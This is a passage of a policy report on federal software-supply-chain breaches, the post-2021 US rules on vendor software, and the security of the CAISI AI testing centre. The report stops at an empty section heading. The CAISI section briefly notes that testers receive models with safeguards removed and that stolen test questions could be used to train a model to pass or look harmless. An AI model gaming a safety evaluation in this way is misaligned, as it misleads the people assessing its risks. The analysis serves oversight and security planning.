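On January 17, 2025, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions against Yin Kecheng, a hacker based in Shanghai, for involvement in the breach. OFAC, which the intruders had reportedly entered, imposed the sanctions. Treasury said Yin had been a hacker for more than a decade and was affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, according to The Star's *US targets China-linked 'cyber actor' over Treasury hack* (2025).

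On March 5, under the next administration, the Justice Department unsealed indictments against Yin and another hacker, Zhou Shuai, and the government sanctioned Zhou and his company. Bruce (2025) announced both actions for the State Department in *Sanctions On China-Based Hacker And Data Broker*. Fortune (2025) reported that the charges describe a for-profit campaign against targets including technology companies, think tanks, defence contractors, health care systems and Treasury. The State Department offered $2 million rewards for the two men, who were living in China, according to The Record.

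The indictments complicate the label "state-sponsored". *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) highlights prosecutors' evidence that some of the hackers chose their own targets and then sold what they stole to Chinese government clients. In messages to a colleague, Yin wrote of wanting to break into "a big target" and hoping to earn enough to buy a car. A contractor paid for documents has good reason to copy everything within reach, which would explain the opportunistic theft at Treasury better than an order from Beijing to steal particular files.

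Neither man is likely to stand trial while he stays in China, so no court has tested the evidence. The attribution is still fairly strong, because two administrations accused the same man and prosecutors linked him to the group that Treasury had named in its report. The public evidence is much weaker on who, if anyone, gave Yin instructions.

### More attacks on Remote Support in 2026

Attackers exploited at least two other serious flaws in Remote Support in 2026. Hosted customers, the victims in 2024, were better protected this time than customers who ran the software themselves.

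The first flaw, CVE-2026-1731, let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. The security company Hacktron AI found it in January by using AI to search for variants of known flaws, according to longform.social. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026), BeyondTrust had fixed every hosted instance by February 2. Customers with their own servers had to install the patch themselves unless they had turned on automatic updates. Hacktron estimated that about 8,500 of these servers were reachable from the internet.

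These customers had little time. Rapid7 published a full technical analysis on February 10, and three days later CISA listed the flaw as exploited. By February 20 criminals were using it in ransomware attacks, according to Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026).

BeyondTrust used AI in its own search for flaws and disclosed several more that year, as Cyber Security News' *Critical BeyondTrust Flaws Let Attackers Bypass Access Controls and Gain Unauthorized Access* reports. But an espionage group found another flaw before the company did, and used it on August 29, 2026, to enter a customer's Remote Support server. BeyondTrust began looking for such an attack only after September 27, when news broke of a similar attack on another vendor's devices. It had fixed the hosted instances by October 9 and announced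 the flaw on October 15.

Greig (2026), in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*, reports that the intruders found a way to extract every password and key stored on the server. They then moved into the rest of the victim's network and altered files so their access would survive a restart. A support server is a particularly good place to steal credentials because it may hold them for many of the machines it supports.

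Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) attributes this attack to a suspected Chinese group that Google used to call UNC5221. That is one of the two names in Treasury's report on the 2024 breach, so the same hackers may have returned to the same vendor. But security companies group hackers by similar tools and methods, and often draw the boundaries differently, so a shared label does not prove that the same people were involved.

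BeyondTrust's working assessment is that the group chooses valuable software in advance, keeps a working model of each product in an AI system and uses it continually to develop new attacks, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited BeyondTrust Zero-Day to Take Over Remote Support Servers* (2026). Google's investigators saw that the attackers understood the product's internals very well, though they could have learned them by ordinary study.

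An agency choosing between hosted and self-run remote support therefore faces the same trade-off as with email and document storage.

### How the breach differed from SolarWinds

The SolarWinds intruders altered the vendor's software and waited for customers to install it, whereas the BeyondTrust attackers used the vendor's remote-support key to get into customers' workstations. Comparing separate builds of the software, as SolarWinds later did, would have found nothing wrong at BeyondTrust, because the attackers hadn't changed the software. Limiting what the key could do, or making it work only from BeyondTrust's own machines, would have helped.

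Removing the attackers was also much easier than in 2020, when agencies spent months removing intruders who no longer needed Orion. The 2024 attackers' access seems to have depended on one key. Once BeyondTrust revoked it and the service was offline, Treasury saw no evidence that they could still get in. The passwords they had collected might have given them another way in, but only if Treasury had failed to change them.

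The 2024 intruders took fewer precautions than the makers of Sunburst. The main precaution investigators reported at Treasury was working outside office hours. BeyondTrust noticed the intruders itself, whereas SolarWinds learned of its breach from a customer.

Treasury also knew far more about its losses than it had after SolarWinds. It could count the computers and files within about six weeks. Hardikar credited detailed logs, which Treasury had paid for from a special cybersecurity fund. She had an interest in defending that spending, but the precise figures support her. However, Treasury did not discover the intruders through the logs, and began to investigate only when BeyondTrust called.

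The lengths of the two intrusions are harder to compare. The SolarWinds intruders had access to Treasury's email for 14 weeks and to the vendor's systems for about 23 months. BeyondTrust first noticed something odd on December 2 and revoked the key three days later, but Hardikar's letter doesn't give the dates when the attackers stole the key or opened their first Treasury workstation. Working through more than 400 computers outside office hours probably took longer than three nights, so the attackers may well have had access for weeks before anyone noticed.

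## Federal rules for vendor software since 2021, tested against the breaches

Most federal rules on vendor software date from the response to SolarWinds. By December 2026 the government had made its main demand on vendors optional, replaced its logging rule and set much shorter deadlines for patching. None of these measures would clearly have prevented any of the four breaches. Good logs would have helped most, by exposing intruders sooner or showing what they had taken.

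### The order of May 2021

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after FireEye discovered Sunburst. The order called for vendors to follow secure development practices and to give buyers a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's components. Agencies had 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption. They also had to keep better logs and plan a move to "zero trust".

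Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the agency's own network. OMB's zero trust strategy of January 2022 gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet its targets. One target was a central login system that an agency's applications could share, so that each application would not need its own passwords.

Component lists are most useful when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, as happened with Log4j, because an agency can search the lists for products that contain it. A list for Orion would have looked normal, since the intruders hid Sunburst in one of SolarWinds' own files.

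The order also told procurement officials to add security requirements for vendors to the government's standard contract rules. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called this the core policy change after SolarWinds and reported that it was still unfinished nearly four and a half years later.

GAO found in 2024 that agencies had completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements. That total is a poor measure of how much safer agencies had become, because many of the requirements were tasks such as writing guidance, and GAO had accepted other documents in place of the SolarWinds review that the Cyber Safety Review Board never carried out.

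### Vendor attestation, 2022–2026

In September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain a signed statement from a software producer before using its products. CISA published the form for these statements in March 2024. A senior executive had to confirm that the company built its software in a secure environment, with separate and monitored build systems and multi-factor authentication. The company also had to confirm that it tried to check components from outside suppliers, kept records of where its code came from and looked for flaws before release.

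This was self-attestation, so the government normally relied on the company's word, though a knowingly false statement could lead to prosecution. A company that could not confirm all the points could submit a plan for meeting the remaining ones.

Four days before leaving office in January 2025, Biden signed a second order, Executive Order 14144, to make the system harder to abuse. Vendors would have had to send CISA evidence along with their statements, and CISA would have checked it. The White House would have published the results and could have referred failures to the Justice Department. The order also asked NIST for guidance on how cloud companies should protect their signing keys and tokens.

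President Trump's Executive Order 14306, signed on June 6, 2025, removed the requirements for evidence, checks and publication of results. It kept NIST's work on secure development and cryptographic keys. The original attestation form remained mandatory until OMB's director withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026.

Under the new policy, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), agencies may still ask for the form, and may write contracts that entitle them to an SBOM on request. They must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for judging whether products are safe. An analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), describes this as a move away from a standard government-wide approach. Vendors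 may now face different requirements from each agency, or no requirements at all.

### Whether attestation was paperwork

Vought argued that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He called its processes unproven and burdensome, and said they had kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks. He also objected that the policy ignored insecure hardware. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the requirement had also created some uncertainty for contractors.

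The Biden administration held the opposite view. An agency cannot inspect the build systems of every company it buys from, but it can make an executive sign a statement about them, which gives the executive a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. *Software De-Simplified*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the form was meant to provide a standard way to evaluate the government's software supply chain after SolarWinds. A single form also saves vendors from answering dozens of separate questionnaires.

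"Unproven" is a fair description of the form, because there appears to be no published evidence that it prevented a breach. The BeyondTrust and SharePoint attacks, which both took place while the form was compulsory, are a poor test of it. The form covered how companies develop software, and neither set of attackers tampered with the vendor's build.

The SolarWinds breach is the better test of the form, and the form looks weak against it. The company believed its old build process was common in the industry, so it would probably have signed in good faith. Answering the questions might have led it to guard the build server more closely, but the form did not require a comparison of two independent builds, the check most likely to have exposed the Sunspot malware.

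Biden conceded much of the criticism in his second order, stating that some vendors promised to follow good practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. He planned to have those promises checked, but Trump stopped requiring vendors to make them. The criticism that the rules were just paperwork therefore fits the 2022 form better than the January 2025 version, which the government never tried.

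The new policy depends on agencies assessing their own suppliers, which GAO's 2020 audit found they did badly. GAO appears to have published no government-wide count since May 2021, when none of the 23 civilian agencies had yet fully carried out its recommendations, though it has updated some individual cases. In a separate audit of the Defense Department, GAO made three recommendations about unfinished supply-chain practices and has closed the first, on an agency-wide strategy, as implemented.

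The civilian agencies may have made similar progress in five years, but OMB removed a common safeguard when there was no current public count of how many agencies could replace it. Small agencies are in the weakest position, because a company like Microsoft has little reason to negotiate special terms with them.

### Two logging rules

OMB's first logging rule, issued in August 2021, required agencies to keep most logs immediately usable for 12 months, then in storage for another 18. Agencies had two years to reach the rule's highest logging level. GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline.

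In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) cancelled the old rule on May 22, 2026, and set a less demanding one, arguing that most agencies could not afford to keep vast quantities of data with no clear use. Agencies must now keep their logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must show who did what and which items they opened, changed or destroyed, and must help investigators work out how much data an incident affected. The rule covers systems that vendors run for agencies, and agencies must give CISA and the FBI their logs on request after a suspected breach.

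A year of logs would have covered the intruders' work inside agencies in 2020, but it would be too short for an intruder who returns after three years, as the same group did in Volexity's case.

The memorandum is inconsistent about the six months. Its minimum requirements include them, but its scale for measuring progress requires only three searchable months at the "advanced" level, the highest with a deadline for agencies. The scale requires six months only at the next level, which is voluntary in practice because it has no deadline.

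The deadlines depend on when CISA publishes a reference design for logging, which was due by August 20, 2026. If it published the design that day, agencies must reach the lowest acceptable level by December 18 and the advanced level by July 2027. So in early December, the old rule no longer applied and agencies did not yet have to meet any level of the new one.

Some agencies were still behind after a breach. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, a 2025 GAO report urged Treasury to resolve 21 open recommendations, some of them on event logging and multi-factor authentication. Treasury had logged enough to count the files intruders opened through BeyondTrust, so the shortcomings may have been in other parts of the department.

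### FedRAMP and hosted services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves hosted services for government use. An outside assessor usually tests a service against NIST's security controls, and agencies can then reuse the results instead of repeating the work. Each agency still decides whether to use the service.

Microsoft's hosted email for government had been approved, but this did not protect the State Department in 2023. A general assessment of a very large service can easily miss a single old signing key or an error in the code that checks tokens.

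Until recently, most approved services only had to scan for known flaws once a month. FedRAMP (2026) decided in June that this was no longer enough and brought forward stricter rules, which apply from December 7, 2026. Providers must work out which flaws outsiders can reach over the internet, and must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the evidence shows otherwise. They may block the route to a flaw instead of patching it immediately. A service that has not complied by December 7 can keep its approval under a correction plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the approval.

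These rules should make providers faster, but a secure service requires more than approval. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined three security practices at State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, including whether the agencies ensured that their contractors complied. The results varied, and the best was from one agency that had all three practices fully in place for two of its systems.

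### Three days to patch

Since 2021, CISA has kept a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and it sets civilian agencies a deadline for fixing each one. Agencies usually had 14 to 21 days, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. SecurityWeek noted that the original directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late.

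In June 2026 a new directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), replaced those deadlines with a scale based on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control?

The answers place each flaw in one of four groups. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, weekends included, and others within 14 or 60 days. The least dangerous can wait until the next major upgrade. CISA says the deadlines are short because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Agencies had to update their policies by August and must meet the new deadlines starting December 7, 2026.

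For some of the most dangerous flaws, the agency must also check for signs that somebody got in before it installed the patch. This helps because the SharePoint attackers stole keys that could still work after an agency had fixed the server. In its guidance, CISA recommends deciding within two hours of a flaw's listing whether it needs this check, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

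The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA has listed them, or flaws that have no patch. These are the flaws a foreign intelligence service is most likely to save for an important target.

In October 2026, before the new deadlines took effect, CISA ordered civilian agencies to patch two flaws in PHP within three days. PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. The flaws became public on October 20, and some governments took their own websites offline. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA added the flaws to its list on the evening of Monday, October 26, and set the deadline for Thursday. Patches had been available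 since about October 21, so an agency that waited for the listing had already been exposed for about five days when the three-day period began.

It was unclear at first whether anyone had broken in through the flaws. Two security companies said they had seen successful attacks but later retracted the claims, and CISA told Greig that its definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. The day after the listing, Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported what looked like the first success, in which an attacker ran code on a decoy server operated by the AI company Perplexity. CISA was right not to wait for a confirmed break-in, because a deadline that starts only then is too late for at least one victim.

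It is unclear how many federal systems use PHP. An agency without a good inventory would have had to spend part of its three days finding them.

### The end of the review board and of the SEC's suit

The Cyber Safety Review Board was one of two other measures meant to hold vendors accountable after failures. By January 2025 it had completed three reviews, including the one on Microsoft, and was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. On the first day of the new administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, saying it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. The telephone investigation stopped, and the board appears to have no replacement.

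The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that they had described cyber risks in general, hypothetical terms while knowing of serious problems at the company. The SEC had never sued a security executive over a cybersecurity matter before, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*.

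In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the case, ruling that the charges "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation", according to The Record. The main surviving claim concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website about its security practices. On November 20, 2025, the two sides agreed to end the case "with prejudice", which prevents the SEC from bringing the claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the notice of dismissal, attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and gives no view on whether the claims were true.

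SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication and hoped it would reassure other security chiefs, many of whom had feared that the case would discourage people from doing their jobs. The fear was reasonable, because an executive who might be sued over a frank internal warning may not write one. But the surviving claim was also the closest thing to a test of a false attestation. Without a trial, vendors still do not know what consequences they would face for overstating their security to the public.

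### The rules against the four breaches

The table assumes that agencies and vendors had followed each rule properly at the time of the breach, which many had not.

| Measure | SolarWinds, 2020 | Microsoft email, 2023 | BeyondTrust, 2024 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component lists (SBOMs) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Inventories of software in use | Faster clean-up | No effect | No effect | Faster patching |
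| Vendor attestation | Slim chance of preventing it | No effect | Probably no effect | Probably no effect |
| Logging | Might have shortened it; would have shown more of the loss | Shortened it at State; could have at Commerce | Did not reveal it, but showed the loss | Might have shown the theft of keys |
| Zero trust and central login | Might have limited the spread | No effect | Might have prevented it | Might have limited the spread |
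| FedRAMP approval | Did not apply | Did not prevent it | Might have spared Treasury | Did not apply |
| Three-day patching | No effect | No effect | No effect | Too late for the first victims; would have protected others |

The evidence is strongest for logging. The same hackers broke into email accounts at the State and Commerce Departments in 2023, and only State, which had the mailbox log, detected them itself. The 2021 rule had not by itself ensured that every agency had this log, partly because Microsoft charged extra for it. Microsoft began giving it to all federal agencies in 2024.

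In 2020, better logs would probably have helped agencies more in working out what they had lost than in detecting the intruders, who evaded even FireEye for months. Inventories would have helped with the clean-up. GAO's Jennifer Franks said many agencies struggled to respond to SolarWinds because they lacked visibility into their own systems, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Urge ‘Trust and Verify’ as Supply Chain Cyber Risks Shift*.

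The entry for zero trust at Treasury is more speculative. If Treasury's technicians had used only the central login that OMB's strategy called for, the attackers might have found no local password worth resetting with the stolen BeyondTrust key. But administrators commonly keep at least one local account in case the central system fails, and the key may have allowed other actions that BeyondTrust did not describe.

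It is also unclear whether FedRAMP would have protected Treasury. The attack reportedly did not affect BeyondTrust's FedRAMP instances, so Treasury might have been safe if it had used one. But that may be only because the stolen key did not work on those instances, and a different key might have worked.

Patching would have made no difference to three of the breaches. In the 2020 SolarWinds breach, the update itself contained the malicious code, so agencies that were slow to install it were safer than those that installed it promptly. This doesn't undermine the new deadlines, which apply to known flaws and not to every routine update, but an agency that updates faster does depend more heavily on the vendor's build system.

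The patch deadlines fit the SharePoint breach best, but even there they would have come too late for some agencies. CISA added the new flaw to its list on July 20, 2025, and gave agencies one day to act, compared with the three days it now allows. The attacks had already reached the Energy Department on July 18, but an agency that acted quickly could still have avoided the later waves.

The rules protect least against the theft of a vendor's own keys, as happened in 2023 and 2024. The guidance on keys and tokens that Biden requested and Trump kept is meant to address this problem, and NIST published a draft in December 2025. Cloud companies do not have to follow the guidance unless FedRAMP or a contract requires it.

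## AI testing institutes inside the US Commerce Department and the UK science department

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. Foreign hackers broke into the department in 2020 and 2023. AI companies let the centre test models they have not yet released, sometimes with the safeguards removed. NIST has described in some detail what the centre tests, but not the computers and networks it uses. Its British counterpart, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

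### Three names and an unsettled chain of command

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a 2024 announcement since updated. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

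The latest name probably reflects a change of vocabulary more than of mission. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" instead and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). NIST updated the centre's careers page the day after the signing.

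NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page describes a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. Its six teams cover the security of AI agents, chemistry and biology, hacking, the general abilities of the most advanced models, the use of AI in real settings, and partnerships with companies. None was hiring. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

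The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, one lost the job within days of being hired. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months. NIST's director has run the centre since.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, says they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official cited poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

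By early November the arrangement seems to have been looser than that. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money.

The move could also affect security. Officials who work for two organisations may send the same test results through both organisations' email and file storage, and both organisations would then have to protect those results. It is unclear whether the three officials have moved or which systems they would use.

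### What AI companies give the centre

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The institute announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements, which a spokesperson told Axios were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). xAI had already signed an agreement with the institute by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

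NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest official description of this work. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not say how many of these took place before release. The centre also tests models after release and examines Chinese models that anyone can download, so unreleased American models may account for only a small part of the total.

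Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model on public sale may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about what the model can do. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure that ability, but it also makes the test version more useful to a criminal or a foreign government than the one on sale.

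NIST says developers "provide CAISI with models" but does not say how. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and give testers an account or an API key. The centre holds the key, the testers' questions and the model's answers, but not the model. The developer can instead hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for the centre to run on its own or rented machines. A developer can cancel a stolen key, as BeyondTrust did in 2024, but cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

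NIST does not mention holding model weights in any of its main descriptions of the centre. The centre would not need the weights for most tests, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to share them. The centre therefore more likely works through the developer's servers in most cases, but the public descriptions don't rule out exceptions.

| Material | What is known |
|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | NIST confirms it |
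| Versions with reduced or removed safeguards | NIST says developers provide them frequently |
| Weights of unreleased models | NIST's descriptions of the centre do not mention them |
| Weights of Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek V4 | Public, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them |
| Security flaws in companies' AI systems | The centre has found some and reported them to OpenAI and Anthropic |
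| Unpublished test questions | An outside partner has developed some with the centre |

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI and AISI found security flaws in the two companies' systems, and that the companies then made improvements. Until the flaws were fixed, the testers presumably had notes on how to attack products with a very large number of users.

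Test questions are also sensitive. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions and the first from its partnership with the centre. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that developers of such a test must keep the questions away from models, because models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. Someone who stole the questions could train a model to pass the test or to look harmless.

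The centre now publishes less of its work, so its files hold more information that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. By August, members of Congress were asking about the lack of reports.

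On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked the public to comment on a draft from the centre about methods for evaluating "uplift", the help that a person gets from an AI model beyond what that person could already do. The pause in the centre's publishing applied to findings about particular models, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

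### Who else sees the results

The centre shares its work with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and leads. The first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
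- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members develop test methods together, assess national security risks, run joint exercises in which they try to make a model misbehave, and contribute their own technical infrastructure. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in the centre's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

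This makes sense for a unit with $10 million a year. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one, and they work at the Energy Department's laboratories. But findings about a single model may end up on the systems of several departments, each with its own vendors and security record. The taskforce's announcement does not explain how members exchange files or who may keep copies.

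The company Scale has also worked with the centre since 2025, and NIST lists a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. The centre has another agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main buying agency, to support the evaluation of AI products that agencies are considering buying. Partners can do this work without seeing developers' secrets, and Scale evaluated about 30 models on DualChem. But each partnership adds another organisation whose systems may hold some of the centre's material.

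### Classified testing and Executive Order 14409

CAISSI's work is mainly unclassified. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

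In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* said that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST had said only that the agreements "support" such testing, which suggests that it is optional. Cybersecurity Dive also described the testing as something the taskforce would allow. That article's editors later noted that NIST had removed its press release, without giving a reason.

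The distinction affects how well the material is protected, because classified networks are cut off from the internet. If most of the centre's tests run on unclassified systems, most of its results are probably there too, at least until someone classifies them.

Classified testing may also require someone to bring in a copy of the model's weights. Testers on a classified network cannot connect to a company's public service over the internet, so they need a copy unless the developer already runs the model on systems approved for classified work. If the government ever holds the weights of an unreleased model, a classified facility is therefore a likely place for them.

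A month after the new agreements, the president gave the most sensitive tests of AI models' hacking ability to agencies outside the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, calls for a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It puts the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge. They only have to consult Commerce, through NIST's director, and the order never names CAISI.

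The agencies first decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then determines, after consulting other officials, whether a given model qualifies. Finally, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

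Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by its August deadline. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the framework, but the details are unclear.

The order makes access to what developers hand over subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It does not define "appropriate" or specify whether "access" includes taking a copy of the model.

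The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. Companies that take part may also face closer questions about how they designed and trained their models. The answers would be valuable to a rival company or a foreign government even if the weights never left the developer.

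Outside experts have focused more on who makes the decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, but the proposal would give another group of organisations access to the material.

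The NSA is probably better equipped than NIST to keep secrets, since handling classified material is most of its work. But the order sets up a process only for hacking, so CAISI's unclassified evaluations remain especially important for chemistry and biology.

### The IT behind CAISSI

A unit of CAISI's size is unlikely to run its own email or login system, so it very probably uses NIST's and perhaps some of the Commerce Department's. Much of the evidence about the department's vendors comes from the breaches.

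| Function | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Email | Microsoft hosted Commerce mailboxes in 2023, including the secretary's |
| Identity | Microsoft, at least for the accounts on its email service |
| Network management | Not established for NIST; the SolarWinds intruders reached another Commerce bureau in 2020 |
| Cloud computing for tests | Not established |
| Remote support | Not established |

NIST probably used Microsoft's email service too. Commerce checked its other bureaus against Microsoft's records in 2023, and it would have had little reason to do so if they didn't use the service.

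If the centre's staff still use that service, Microsoft runs the email system of the people who test its models. The centre also tests models from four other developers, so some of that email may concern Microsoft's competitors. There is no evidence that Microsoft has misused this position, and a company that read its customers' email would risk far more than it could gain. But a thief with a Microsoft signing key, like the one stolen in 2023, might be able to read about several companies' models.

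The names of NIST's other suppliers are probably easier to find than the gaps in the table suggest. Federal contract records list purchases, but agencies often buy licences through resellers, so a record may name the reseller instead of the maker. Privacy assessments can help too. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Privacy Impact Assessment* for the Baldrige programme, which gives awards to well-run organisations, lists an outside body, the American Society for Quality, among the components that process personal data. Neither kind of record would necessarily show which products CAISI's testers use.

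The most important unknown is whether the centre has a separate network, which NIST's main pages about the centre do not mention. One team's duties include building infrastructure for large-scale evaluations, so the centre has, or is building, some of its own test systems. Good practice would be to keep these apart from office computers, because a test may involve an AI agent that is trying to break into other systems. Even a well-isolated test system would not protect a report that someone writes in Word and emails to a colleague.

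### What inspectors found at Commerce

Commerce's inspector general has repeatedly criticised the department's security. FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* (2022) described an audit that found many inaccuracies in the plans meant to record how each system is protected. The inspector general found "a pervasive problem" with this documentation and concluded that staff did not know their own systems well. Commerce disputed how the audit report described some findings but accepted all six recommendations.

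A later audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management*, deals more directly with NIST. It covers the department's part in Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a CISA programme that gives agencies tools for tracking the devices and software on their networks. The audit found that the data was not good enough to fully support the department's oversight, and that NIST did not consistently control changes to the programme's information system or test them thoroughly.

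Both findings matter for vendor software. A department with poor data may not know where it runs a product newly found to be dangerous, as happened at the Federal Aviation Administration with SolarWinds. Weak control of changes makes unapproved ones harder to notice. The second finding is also embarrassing because NIST writes the guidance that other agencies follow on managing changes.

The audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General judged the programme's system "relatively secure", with some internal weaknesses. The problems it found were in a monitoring programme for the whole department, so they are only indirect evidence about the machines CAISI uses.

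The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General has continued to review the department's information security. In November 2025, its *Audit of the Department’s Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) examined how well the department handles flaws that the public reports in its websites and other internet-facing systems. The office gave the department 60 days to produce a plan for carrying out its recommendations. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists information security among the department's most serious management challenges for the fiscal year. In April 2026, the office announced its next annual evaluation of the department's compliance with federal security law.

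Inspectors general exist to find faults, and most large departments have similar lists of them, so the criticism is poor evidence that Commerce is worse than other departments. It is better evidence that NIST's expertise in writing security guidance does not guarantee good security in its own department.

### AISI in Britain

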